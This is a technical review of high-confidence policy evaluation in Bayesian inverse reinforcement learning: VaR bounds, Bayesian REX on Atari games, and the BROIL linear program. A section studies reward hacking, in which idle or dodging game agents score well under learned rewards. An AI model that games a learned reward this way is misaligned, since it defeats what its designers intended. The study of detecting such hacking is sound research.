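Brown and Niekum report that the Hoeffding bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to match the 0.95-VaR figure from a single demonstration. Their numbers for the Hoeffding bound don't follow from their stated settings. With eight features, a discount factor of 0.9 and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives 101.9 for one demonstration, and matching the VaR figure of 0.94 would take about 11,800. The published value of 142.59 results from a discount factor of 0.95 and $\delta = 0.95$, which suggests that the discount factor was mistyped and the confidence level was entered in place of the failure probability. A smaller uncertainty is whether the VaR rows are bounds, as described in the paper's caption, or average errors, as described in its text. Neither problem changes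 the order of magnitude of the comparison.

The Hoeffding bound is so weak here that beating it proves little. Every cell has one terrain type and the absolute weights sum to 1, so the best and worst cells differ in reward by at most 1. Over a discounted run, no policy can therefore lose more than $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. A bound of 102 or 143 carries no information, and with the stated settings the Hoeffding bound drops below 10 only after 104 demonstrations. Syed and Schapire's formula also isn't the tightest of its kind here. It improves on Abbeel and Ng's earlier one when there are many features, but with eight features the earlier formula gives 96. The comparison with the maximum loss of 10 is more impressive, since a VaR bound of 0.94 from one demonstration rules out nine tenths of the possible range.

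The VaR bound is tighter because it relies on the Boltzmann model, $\beta$ and the prior, whereas the Hoeffding bound holds for any reward that is linear in the features. In this test, the prior was the same uniform distribution from which the true rewards came.

Brown and Niekum also varied the quality of the evaluation policy. They took the optimal policy for the true reward and replaced its action with a worse one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. After one demonstration, the error of the feature-count bound was four times that of the loosest VaR bound. As the policies got worse, accuracy fell for every bound except the 0.99-VaR. The feature-count bound lost accuracy because it relied on an estimate of the demonstrator's behaviour from only one of the nine starting places. After nine demonstrations, the VaR bounds were nearly exact for policies close to optimal, and their accuracy stayed above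 95 per cent even when the policy took a worse action in more than three quarters of the cells.

### Ranking drivers and improving a route

Often, one must choose among several available policies. Brown and Niekum tested this in a driving simulator where a car moves faster than the traffic on a three-lane highway and can leave the road on either side. The reward had six features, one for each lane, one for each of the two off-road strips, and one for being in a collision. The only demonstration was 100 steps of driving in which the car changed lanes at random but avoided collisions and stayed on the road.

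The three candidate policies were a safe driver who prefers the right lane, a driver who stays on the road but ignores other cars, and a driver who stays on the road and tries to hit other cars. The figures below are averages over 20 repetitions.

| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | 0.95-VaR bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
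| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The VaR bound ranks the policies correctly, but the feature-count bound ranks the safe driver last, behind the one who aims at other cars. With a discount factor of 0.9, a car that stays in the right lane accumulates nearly 10 on the right-lane feature, while a demonstrator who divides the time evenly among three lanes accumulates about a third of that. Collisions are brief, so even a reckless driver accumulates less on the collision feature. The feature-count bound assumes the worst case, in which all the reward weight falls on the feature with the largest difference, so it allows for the possibility that the demonstrator could care only about lanes.

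The posterior gives this a low probability because it depends on the demonstrator's individual choices. The demonstrator showed no consistent preference among the lanes but did steer away from cars, so reward functions that ignore collisions give those choices a low likelihood.

This test is modest because the three policies differ so much in safety that anyone who knew what a collision was could rank them without an algorithm. The experiment also had no true reward function, so it could check the order of the bounds but not their size. The safe driver's bound of 0.85 is not far below the bound of 1.09 for a driver who collides with other cars 13.65 times on average, which suggests that one demonstration left considerable doubt about how bad a collision is.

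Brown and Niekum then used the bound to change a policy. On a small grid of red and white cells with an exit in the middle, the agent saw one demonstration and had to reach the exit from a different starting cell. The demonstration showed that red was worse than white but not by how much. Under the most likely reward, red was only slightly worse, and the policy for that reward crossed red cells.

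A hill-climbing procedure started from that policy and computed the 0.99-VaR that would result from each possible change of action in a single cell. It adopted the change that reduced the VaR most, then repeated the process until no single change reduced it further. The final policy went around the red cells. This route gives up a little reward if red is nearly as good as white, but avoids a large loss if red is terrible.

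The procedure is slow because a grid of 81 cells with four actions has 243 single changes to assess at each step. It can also get stuck, since avoiding a patch of red may require changing the actions in several cells at once when no single change helps. Because the VaR of a loss is not convex, the procedure is not guaranteed to find the best policy. Brown and Niekum offered it as an illustration and suggested that more sophisticated optimizers could replace it. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) later used the same bound to choose which questions to ask the demonstrator.

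### The price of solving the task again and again

Once the reward samples exist, assessing another policy takes little computation. The sampler has already computed the optimal values for every reward it kept, because the likelihood depends on them. For a new policy, the system computes one vector of feature expectations and takes its dot product with each of the 495 or so weight vectors. It then subtracts these products from the stored optimal values and sorts the differences.

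Producing the samples takes a lot of computation because the sampler has to solve the task again for every proposal, including those it rejects and the 19 out of 20 recorded vectors it later throws away. A chain of 10,000 steps therefore requires solving about 10,000 planning problems, and running one chain on each of the 200 grids requires solving about two million.

That is feasible with 81 cells and a known map of the transitions. The driving simulator supplied no transition probabilities, so Brown and Niekum had to estimate the action values by Q-learning, which learns them from repeated simulated trials. They name the need to solve for a policy again and again as one of the main drawbacks of their method. If a robot needed one hour to learn a good policy for a single reward function, a chain of 10,000 steps would take more than a year.

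## Can such bounds be computed when the task is too large to solve repeatedly?

The sampler has to solve the task for every candidate reward because its likelihood contains the optimal action values $Q^*_R(s,a)$. A method for large tasks must either approximate those values with little computation or use a likelihood that does not contain them. Brown and colleagues changed the likelihood in their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), which learns from preferences between recorded runs. They tested it on Atari video games, where the input is the screen image and learning to play under a single reward function takes hours.

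### Preferences in place of optimal actions

Bayesian REX starts from a set of recorded runs $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_m$ and a list $\mathcal{P}$ of pairs $(i,j)$ in which someone preferred $\tau_j$ to $\tau_i$. Write $R(\tau)$ for the total reward along a run, without discounting. The likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons:

$$P(D, \mathcal{P} \mid R) = \prod_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}} \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}.$$

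The inverse temperature $\beta$ now represents how reliably the person prefers the run with the higher total. The runs can be poor, and not every pair needs a label. The labels can also come from an automatic source, such as a record of a learner improving at the task, in which later attempts count as better.

In the route example, a person's preference for the detour has the same likelihood as a demonstrator's choice of the detour at the fork, because the two actions at the fork lead to exactly the two routes being compared. In a larger task, however, computing the softmax over actions requires a planner to find the best continuation after every possible action, and to do so again for each candidate reward. Computing the preference likelihood only requires summing the rewards along two recorded runs.

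Preferences take less computation to use than demonstrations, but they provide less information. A demonstrated action is evidence against every alternative in that state, whereas a preference compares only two runs. Brown and colleagues compared the methods on 100 random 6-by-6 grids, small enough for both, by optimizing a policy for the average reward function under each posterior. With two optimal demonstrations, the older Bayesian method's policy had an average loss of 0.044. With two random runs ranked by the true reward, Bayesian REX's policy had an average loss of 1.779, because two runs yield only one comparison. With ten runs each, which gave Bayesian REX 45 comparisons, the losses were 0.020 for the older method and 0.019 for Bayesian REX.

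Bayesian REX needs runs of varied quality. When the researchers supplied only optimal demonstrations and ranked them above random runs, its loss levelled off at 0.034, while the older method reached 0.006 with 30 demonstrations. The older method did much worse on the ranked random runs, with a loss of about 3, because it treated them as nearly optimal. All the rankings in this test were correct, which favours Bayesian REX because it relies on them.

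### One product for all the samples

A deep network can represent a reward for screen images, but a sampler that changed all the network's weights would have to rerun it on every recorded step for each proposal. Brown and colleagues therefore train the network first, on the same 12 demonstrations they later use for inference. The network learns to turn four successive screens into 64 numbers. It trains on the preference labels and on tasks that need no labels, such as predicting which action came between two screens or how far apart in time they are. Brown and colleagues then freeze the network and treat the 64 numbers as features $\phi(s)$, so that $R(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$ and the sampler changes only $w$.

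With a linear reward, the total reward of a run $\tau$ is $w^\top \Phi_\tau$, where $\Phi_\tau = \sum_{s \in \tau} \phi(s)$. The system computes and stores this vector once for each run. With 12 runs, evaluating a proposed $w$ then takes 12 dot products of length 64, or 768 multiplications, and doesn't require playing the game during sampling.

The system estimates a policy's feature expectations $\Phi_\pi$ by running the policy 100 times and averaging the feature totals, again without discounting. If the rows of a matrix $W$ are the sampled weight vectors, the product $W\Phi_\pi$ gives the policy's expected return under each sample, and the bound is the 5th percentile of these returns.

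Brown and colleagues report that drawing 100,000 samples from 66 preference labels, one for each pair of the 12 demonstrations, took about five minutes on a laptop without its graphics processor. The older method would have required more than ten hours of reinforcement learning on a powerful graphics card for a single sample. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take over a century. The comparison leaves out the time to train the features, and neighbouring samples are nearly identical because the chain moves in such small steps, but neither comes close to accounting for the difference in time.

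The 100 trial runs may matter more in practice. They are harmless in a video game, but a hospital robot cannot lift 100 patients to find out whether its lifting policy is safe. It would need a good simulator or a policy cautious enough to try on patients. The bound also treats the estimated feature expectations as exact, so it does not account for chance variation in those runs.

Bayesian REX also bounds expected return rather than policy loss, because computing policy loss would require solving the task for the best achievable return under each reward sample. Brown and colleagues fix the reward scale by requiring the weights to have Euclidean length 1, but the features are learned and have no natural unit. A bound of 31.5 therefore does not translate into game points, and it is informative only when compared with another policy's bound under the same reward samples.

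### The problem that the bound should solve

Brown and colleagues state the general task as high-confidence policy evaluation for imitation learning. The inputs are an MDP without its reward function, an evaluation policy $\pi_{\text{eval}}$, demonstrations $D$, a confidence parameter $\delta$, and a performance statistic $g$ that assigns a number to a policy under a reward function. The problem is to find a lower bound $\hat g$ such that

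$$\Pr\big(g(\pi_{\text{eval}}, R^*) \ge \hat g(\pi_{\text{eval}}, D)\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $R^*$ is the demonstrator's true reward function. Here $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the policy's true performance is below the stated bound.

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, evaluating a new policy from data that another policy produced. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) calls the imitation learning version significantly more challenging. In imitation learning, the demonstrator's policy is unknown and the data contain no rewards, whereas in reinforcement learning the data include the true rewards and usually come from a known policy.

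The proposed bound is the $\delta$-quantile of $g$ over the reward samples. With expected return as the statistic and $\delta = 0.05$, this is the VaR at $\alpha = 0.95$. It solves the stated problem only if the true reward can be treated as another draw from the posterior. Brown and colleagues use the quantile without adding a margin for sampling error, as they did in the bound on policy loss. For the Atari tests, they ran the sampler for 200,000 steps, dropped the first 5,000 and kept every 20th, which left 9,750 samples. If these were independent, a margin at 95 per cent confidence would lower the bound by only about 35 places in the sorted list of $g$ values.

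### Policies that play and a policy that does nothing

Partly trained agents produced the 12 demonstrations for each game. The researchers ranked these by the true game score, which they hid from the learner. They then computed bounds for four evaluation policies, A to D, which were successive stages of an agent trained on the true score. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, these policies averaged 481, 703, 1,829 and 2,587 points. Their bounds rose in the same order, at 7.9, 11.9, 24.9 and 31.5. The bounds ranked C and D correctly even though both policies outscored the best demonstration, which had 1,332 points.

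Better policies also survived longer, so a learned reward that adds a little for every step would rank these four policies correctly without reflecting the goal of the game. To check whether this had happened, the researchers added a policy that never presses a button. In Beam Rider, this policy survives until the emulator stops after 99,994 steps, with a score of zero. Its average return over the reward samples was 102.5, the highest of the five, but its bound was −1,557.1, far below that of policy A.

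The average is about 0.001 per idle step, and the bound is about −0.016 per idle step. An idle step has a slightly positive reward under some reward samples and a slightly negative one under others, and these small differences add up over a run of 100,000 steps.

The result for Breakout was less reassuring. In this game, the player bounces a ball to break layers of bricks, and the idle policy never releases the ball. The researchers also evaluated a policy they had trained on the most probable reward in the posterior.

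| Breakout policy | True score | Mean return | Bound | Mean after two more rankings | Bound after two more rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Trained on most probable reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Does nothing | 0.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

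Anyone who chose by the initial bound would have picked policy D and rejected a policy that scored almost ten times as much. Brown and colleagues explain that the best demonstration scored only 32, so no demonstration reached the top layers of bricks. The rankings could not rule out a reward function under which only the lower layers should be hit. On this explanation, the low bound fairly reflects uncertainty about a very unfamiliar way of playing. The idle policy's bound is harder to defend because it is higher than policy A's, even though policy A breaks a brick or two.

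The researchers then added one run of the trained policy, ranked above all 12 demonstrations, and one idle run, ranked below them. This gave 25 new comparisons, and after resampling, all six policies were in the right order. The correction is impressive for so little labelling, but the added runs came from the same two policies that the bounds had misjudged, so the test doesn't show whether the new posterior would correctly rank other good or idle strategies.

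In Enduro, a racing game, the bounds ranked all seven policies in the order of their true scores. The bound was −31.7 for the idle policy, between 48.2 and 192.9 for policies A to D, and 547.5 for a policy trained on the posterior's average reward, which scored 497 points, more than twice as many as D. The paper's discussion of this result swaps the two trained policies, but its evaluation table matches the main results. The idle policy's race lasted 3,322 steps, the same as policy A's, so it had no advantage in length here.

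Seaquest was the worst failure. The idle policy again lasted 99,994 steps and scored nothing, yet its bound was 842.5, while the best bound among the four playing policies was 25.4. Under the learned reward, its average return was about 0.025 per step, the same as policy D earned by playing. At least 95 per cent of the sampled reward functions gave idling a positive total.

| Game | Steps the idle policy lasts | Its mean return | Its bound | Policy A's bound | Policy D's bound |
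|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 99,994 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Seaquest | 99,994 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 10.8 | 25.3 |
| Breakout | 7,000 | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Enduro | 3,322 | 245.9 | −31.7 | 48.2 | 192.9 |
| Space Invaders | 504 | 18.8 | 3.8 | 20.6 | 63.8 |

In Enduro and Space Invaders, the mean return alone ranks the idle policy last. The bound was needed only in the three games where idling prolongs the run. It fully corrected the ranking by mean return in Beam Rider and partly corrected it in Breakout. It failed in Seaquest until the researchers added 3,000 steps of idling as the lowest-ranked demonstration, which lowered the idle policy's bound to −578.2.

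The prior may contribute to the problem. Brown and colleagues excluded any weights that give the lowest-ranked demonstration a negative total, so that a learning algorithm could optimize the resulting rewards well. They argue that this shifts the range of returns without affecting the ranking likelihood. But adding a constant to the reward for every step leaves the likelihood unchanged only if the runs have equal length. Otherwise it raises the totals of long runs more than those of short ones, so the prior can bias the posterior toward rewards for survival.

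### Human players who cheat on purpose

One of the researchers also played the games in several deliberate styles, and the team bounded the return of each recorded run. In Beam Rider, where every run lasted 1,000 steps, a good attempt scored 1,092 points and had a bound of 5.8, while a poor attempt scored 396 and had a bound of 4.5. A third run, in which the player moved about and fired constantly while trying not to hit anything, scored 176 and had a bound of 2.4. The lowest bound, 0.8, was for a run in which the player sought out enemy bullets and never fired. The bounds rank the four runs correctly. The third run is the most informative because it looks like ordinary play and differs mainly in whether the shots hit.

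The bounds also ranked the four human Enduro runs in a sensible order. The bounds were −113.2 for good driving, −130.4 for alternately passing cars and letting them pass, −160.6 for staying beside the last car, and −214.3 for ramming other cars. Oddly, the good human driver, who scored 177 points in 3,325 steps, had a lower bound than computer policy A, which scored 7, and even the idle car. If both tests used the same reward samples, the ranking fails when human runs are compared with computer policies.

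Run length again affected the bounds in Space Invaders. A player who hid behind a shelter without shooting survived for 938 steps and received a bound of 39.0. A player who shot only the aliens in two columns scored 315 points but survived for 728 steps and received a bound of 25.9. When the researchers compared only the first 600 steps of each run, the three styles that hit the most aliens moved to the top. Cutting runs to equal length helps detect this fault, but it does not correct the reward samples, and a policy in use will run for as long as it can.

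### Low value at risk as a sign of reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high learned or programmed reward without achieving what the designer wanted. The idle Beam Rider policy is a clear example. It has a high mean return but a very low VaR, and Brown and colleagues cautiously suggest that this combination may be one way to detect such policies.

They tried a second hack in Beam Rider, using a policy that an earlier version of their method had produced. It alternates between pressing left and right, which keeps the ship between two lines of enemy fire. They compared this policy with two others over the first 2,000 steps. The hack scored 2 points and received the lowest bound, 10.2. An agent trained on the true score earned 2,135 points and received a bound of 19.5. An agent trained on the most probable reward from Bayesian REX scored 649 but received the highest bound,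 38.1. Because all three runs had the same length, survival cannot explain why the bounds ranked the last two agents in the wrong order.

A wide gap between mean and VaR shows that the reward samples disagree about a policy. They often disagree when the policy does something the demonstrations never covered, and such a policy may be excellent. The best Breakout policy and the idle Beam Rider player both had a high mean and a bound in the negative hundreds, so a strict limit on VaR would have rejected both.

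The opposite error is more dangerous. All the samples share the same 64 features and the same 12 ranked runs, so they can all be wrong in the same way. In Seaquest, the samples assigned high value to idling, and the resulting bound gave no reason for concern. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the sampler explores the posterior quickly, and the preferences are accurate. They leave open how to tell when the features lack something relevant.

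A low bound is therefore better used as a reason to watch the policy and rank one of its runs than as a final judgment of the policy. In Breakout and Seaquest, one or two such rankings corrected the order. However, someone has to suspect the policy first, and a high bound gives no reason to inspect a hack. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) looks for unfamiliarity directly, without reward samples. It trains a small network to predict frozen features on familiar data and treats a large prediction error as a warning when a language model picks the best of several answers. Such a signal could catch a hack on which all the reward samples agree, but it would probably also flag an unfamiliar policy that plays well.

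### Faster samplers and narrower guarantees

Later work has also reduced the computation needed to learn from demonstrations, without switching to preferences. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends MCMC to continuous environments but still requires a lot of computation. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* fits an approximate distribution over the optimal action values. It can learn from raw pixels and was tested on two Atari games. Either method could supply reward samples for a bound when only unranked demonstrations are available.

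*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents a method for learning from preferences without repeated sampling runs. The method restricts the weights of a whole reward network to a 200-dimensional space and keeps a normal distribution over that space, updating it after each new preference. In simulated control tasks with 60 preferences, it was over 40 times faster than MCMC on the last layer, which had to restart its chain after every answer. Zhou and Biyik use the samples to choose questions and leave reward hacking to future work. The samples could also be used to bound a policy, but each sampled network would have to process the policy's runs separately. A single matrix-vector product would not be enough, because the sampled weights lie throughout the network and the return is not linear in them.

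The linear shortcut still works for some reward models used with language models. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes reward models that apply a linear function to a learned summary of each prompt and answer, with a normal approximation to the posterior over the function's weights. The average of these summaries over a language model's answers serves as the feature expectations. The formula for the VaR of a normally distributed return would then give a bound without any sampling, although *RewardUQ* itself uses the posterior to estimate uncertainty about individual answers.

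Some recent papers prove guarantees from preference data, but for other quantities. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) draws rewards from a posterior and bounds the learner's regret, not the return of a policy that someone else supplies. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) bounds the error in a policy's value when an estimated linear reward replaces the true one. This bound is a limit on the error in the weights, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$ and by the largest possible size of the features. It doesn't depend on which features a policy collects, so the margin is the same for the idle player and the expert.

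The most similar method for language models is in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* by Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025). They learn a cost model from judgements about which of two answers is more harmful, then train a language model to be helpful while keeping its estimated cost low. They then test the model on a separate set of prompts. If an upper confidence bound on its average cost exceeds the permitted level, the algorithm returns no model. Here $\delta$ is the allowed probability, over the draw of test prompts, of returning a model whose expected cost is too high. In 30 trials with $\delta = 0.1$, the algorithm never returned an unsafe model. However, every candidate passed the final test, so the trials did not show the test rejecting an unsafe one.

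Chittepu and colleagues account for the limited number of prompts but treat the learned cost model as exact, whereas Bayesian REX varies the reward and takes the average over runs as given. If the cost model overlooks a kind of harm, more test prompts will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong average. Repeating the test under many sampled cost models would reveal some of this uncertainty, provided the samples disagree about that harm.

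## How is a policy chosen that balances expected return against the bad cases?

Reward samples can show that a policy is risky without showing which policy would be better. Brown and Niekum search for a policy with lower VaR by hill climbing, but the search can get stuck on one much worse than the best. In BROIL, Brown and colleagues replace VaR with CVaR and maximize it together with the average outcome. Standard software can then find the best policy exactly for tasks small enough to list state by state.

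### Weighing the average against the tail

Let $\psi(\pi, R)$ measure how well policy $\pi$ performs if the reward function is $R$. The obvious measure is the expected return $\rho(\pi, R)$. BROIL looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)],$$

where the expectation and the CVaR both range over the reward posterior. The trade-off weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the agent is risk-neutral, and at $\lambda = 0$ it cares only about the tail.

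In the route example at $\alpha = 0.90$, the shortcut has an average return of −6.5 and a CVaR of −23, so its score is $-23 + 16.5\lambda$. The detour scores −8 at every $\lambda$. The shortcut scores higher only if $\lambda$ is above $15/16.5$, or about 0.91, which means weighting the average return more than ten times as heavily as the CVaR.

The threshold also depends on $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.80$ the shortcut's CVaR is −14.5 and the threshold is 0.81. At $\alpha = 0.50$ they are −9 and 0.40. Raising $\alpha$ above 0.90 changes neither value, because the tail already consists entirely of the hypothesis that red carries a penalty of 20.

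Together, $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ determine how much extra weight the bad cases receive. The tail contributes to both terms of the objective, so its total weight is $(1-\alpha)\lambda + (1-\lambda) = 1 - \alpha\lambda$. With $\alpha = 0.90$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the worst tenth of the posterior has a weight of 0.55. The agent then judges the shortcut as a risk-neutral agent would if it believed that red carried a penalty of 20 with probability 0.55. The worst cases depend on the policy, so one cannot reweight the posterior once and then plan as usual.

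### The linear program

Searching over state-action occupancies instead of policies makes the search tractable. The occupancy $u(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Under any reward function $R_i$, the expected return is $\sum_{s,a} u(s,a) R_i(s,a)$, which is linear in $u$.

In a valid set of occupancies $u$, the visits to each state equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted visits that arrive from other states. These flow constraints are also linear, and any non-negative $u$ that satisfies them is the set of occupancies of some policy.

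The one part of the objective that is not linear is the shortfall $\max(0, \sigma - \psi_i)$ in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR, where $\psi_i$ is the performance under reward sample $i$. The remedy is a new variable $z_i$ for each sample, which must be at least 0 and at least $\sigma - \psi_i$. If $p_i$ is the probability of sample $i$ (usually $1/N$) and $p_0$ the distribution over starting states, the program is

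$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{u,\,\sigma,\,z}\quad & \lambda \sum_i p_i\,\psi_i(u) + (1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i z_i\Big)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & z_i \ge \sigma - \psi_i(u), \quad z_i \ge 0 \quad \text{for every sample } i,\\
& \sum_a u(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,u(s',a') \quad \text{for every state } s,\\
& u(s,a) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every state and action.}
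\end{aligned}
$$

Because $z_i$ enters the objective with a minus sign, maximizing the objective makes each $z_i$ as small as its constraints allow, which is $\max(0, \sigma - \psi_i)$. Normalizing the optimal $u$ over the actions in each state gives the policy, $\pi(a \mid s) = u(s,a) / \sum_b u(s,b)$.

The main text of the paper has the correct objective, but the appendix, which rewrites it as a minimization, prints a plus instead of the minus sign. The bracket there is $\sigma + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i z_i$, still with $z_i \ge 0$, so for any $\lambda$ below 1 a solver could improve the objective without limit by increasing the $z_i$. The plus is still there in Brown and colleagues' March 2024 revision. It would be correct if the constraints were $z_i \le \psi_i - \sigma$ and $z_i \le 0$, which is the convention for maximization in the documentation of mpi-sppy, a software package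 for optimization under uncertainty. The program as printed has no finite solution, so the published results cannot have come from it.

### Why the best policy may be a lottery

BROIL's best policy often randomizes, whereas an ordinary MDP with a known reward always has a deterministic best policy. Suppose two reward functions, A and B, are equally likely, and an agent can go left or right.

| Policy | Return under A | Return under B | Average | CVaR at $\alpha = 0.90$ |
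|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −2 | −10 | −6 | −10 |
| Right | −8 | −6 | −7 | −8 |
| Left with probability 0.2, otherwise right | −6.8 | −6.8 | −6.8 | −6.8 |

Each route does badly under a different reward, so mixing them raises the worst case above that of either route alone. The lottery is the best policy for $\lambda$ below 0.8, and going left is best above 0.8. Going right is never best. Mixing gives no such gain in the original route example, because the detour returns −8 under every reward, so mixing it with the shortcut only averages their scores.

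Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) prove in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* that for every lottery over whole policies, there is a single policy that randomizes separately in each state and has the same expected return. Averaging the occupancies of the policies in the lottery gives this policy.

The lottery hedges only on average over many runs. An agent that makes the trip every day will average about −6.8 whichever reward is true. On any single trip, though, the agent goes either left or right, and going left under reward B returns −10, which is worse than any outcome on the right. For a robot that acts once, the lottery makes that outcome less likely, but the worst possible return is still −10. BROIL compares only expected returns, so it cannot distinguish between these two cases.

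### Protecting the return or the margin over the demonstrator

Expected return is one choice for $\psi$. Brown and colleagues also propose baseline regret, $\rho(\pi,R) - \rho(\pi_E,R)$, where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. Despite the name, higher values are better. In the linear program, this subtracts the demonstrator's return under sample $i$, a constant, from each $\psi_i$. With linear rewards, that return can be computed from an estimate of the demonstrator's feature expectations. At $\lambda = 1$, both choices of $\psi$ select the same policy, because the subtraction shifts every policy's average by the same amount. At lower values of $\lambda$, they can select different policies.

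*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which an expert chooses the top route over the bottom one. The top route returns 100 under one reward function and 70 under another, while the bottom route returns 90 under both. The bottom route has the higher worst-case return, 90 against 70. But the top route is better on baseline regret, because the bottom route can fall 10 short of the expert.

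If the two rewards are equally likely, the bottom route also has the higher average, 90 against 85. BROIL with expected return then chooses the bottom route at every $\lambda$. If BROIL instead uses baseline regret and $\alpha$ is at least one half, it follows the expert's route unless $\lambda$ is above two thirds.

Huang and colleagues use the example to argue for protecting the return, since an agent that takes the top route may get only 70 when 90 was available. But the expert's choice of the top route is evidence against the reward under which the bottom route is better by 20, so a Bayesian posterior would usually give that reward less weight. Huang and colleagues keep both rewards because they accept any reward under which the expert's return is within 25 of the best.

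Protecting the return is also open to a technical objection. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out that the zero of a reward scale is usually arbitrary, and that a risk-averse choice can depend on it. For any two actions, all the features can be shifted so that the second action's features are zero, and it then returns 0 under every reward. A worst-case planner will choose the second action unless the first is better under every reward. A different shift would favour the first action in the same way. Baseline regret avoids this problem because the shift cancels in the subtraction. Potential shaping also cancels if the demonstrator and the agent start from the same places.

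The scale of the weights matters here too, just as it can change how policies rank by loss. When the penalty for a white cell is fixed at 1, the detour's return is constant and both measures give the threshold of 0.91. Brown and colleagues instead scale every weight vector to a Euclidean length of 1 in their experiments with demonstrations. In the route example, this changes the returns as follows.

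| Cost of red relative to white | Posterior probability | Shortcut's return | Detour's return | Shortcut minus detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −2.83 | −5.66 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −1.90 | −2.53 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.1 | −1.15 | −0.40 | −0.75 |

The lowest returns now occur when the penalty for red is no larger than the penalty for white, because white cells then carry a large penalty and the detour crosses eight of them. The shortcut has the better return both on average and in the tail, so an agent that uses return chooses it at every $\lambda$. If the demonstrator took the detour, baseline regret, which measures the margin over the demonstrator, gives the shortcut an average of 1.81 and a CVaR of −0.75, so the agent chooses the detour for $\lambda$ below 0.29. Using return guards against large penalties on all floors, which the agent can do little about except take a shorter path,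 whereas using baseline regret guards against a large penalty on red.

Javed and colleagues explain that, with baseline regret, the agent can still improve on the demonstrator where the posterior has little uncertainty, and it imitates only to hedge where the posterior is uncertain. If the demonstrator had crossed ten white cells, the eight-cell detour would be better under every reward sample and would carry no risk.

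The baseline needs reasonably good demonstrations of a task comparable to the agent's. If the recorded runs began closer to the exit than the agent does, part of the gap between them and the agent is unavoidable, and the tail will again consist of reward functions that penalize every step heavily.

### Methods that consider only the average

If the agent maximizes expected return over the posterior, only the posterior mean of the reward function affects its choice. In the original units, the average penalty for a red cell is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 20 = 3.5$. This is below 5, so the agent takes the shortcut, just as it would if it knew the penalty was 3.5.

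Planning for the most probable reward discards even more information than planning for the mean. If the probabilities of the three costs were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average cost would rise to 5.4, so a planner that used the mean would switch to the detour. The most probable cost would still be 1, even if the 20 became 20,000.

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a widely used method from 2008, also estimates a single reward function. It assumes that the probability of a run grows exponentially with its total reward, and fits the reward weights so that the predicted feature totals match the demonstrator's. The resulting policy is random by design, but it does not account for uncertainty in the fitted weights.

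Risk neutrality is sensible when mistakes are small and separate. Brown and colleagues give the example of a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. Misjudging the pattern does little harm, while avoiding every new pattern would leave a lot of floor dirty. For a manufacturer with thousands of these robots in homes whose owners want different things, many of the errors would also average out. They contrast this with a car that detects an unknown object on the road, where one mistake may be fatal.

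### Methods that consider only the worst case

Other researchers dispense with the average and prepare for the least favourable reward. Syed and colleagues look for the policy with the largest guaranteed margin over the expert. They assume that the true reward is a weighted average of known component rewards $R^1, \dots, R^k$, with weights that are not negative. As with the feature-count bound, the worst weighting puts everything on one component, so the margin to maximize is

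$$v^* = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{j}\,\big[\rho(\pi,R^j) - \rho(\pi_E,R^j)\big].$$

The agent can choose the expert's own policy, which has a margin of zero, so $v^*$ cannot be negative. Apart from estimation error, the agent therefore does at least as well as the expert under every permitted reward, and sometimes much better if the expert performed poorly. The method needs no prior and no model of how people make mistakes. Its linear program uses the same flow constraints as BROIL's and ran up to two orders of magnitude faster than an earlier algorithm for the same goal.

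*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2009) compares the agent with the best policy for each reward instead of with an expert. It minimizes the largest policy loss over all the rewards that fit what the user has stated so far. In Huang's example, the top route can lose 20 and the bottom route 10, but a lottery that takes the bottom route two times in three has an expected loss of at most 6.7 under any of the rewards. The example therefore has three different solutions, depending on whether one guards against a low return, a low margin over the expert, or a large loss relative to the best policy.

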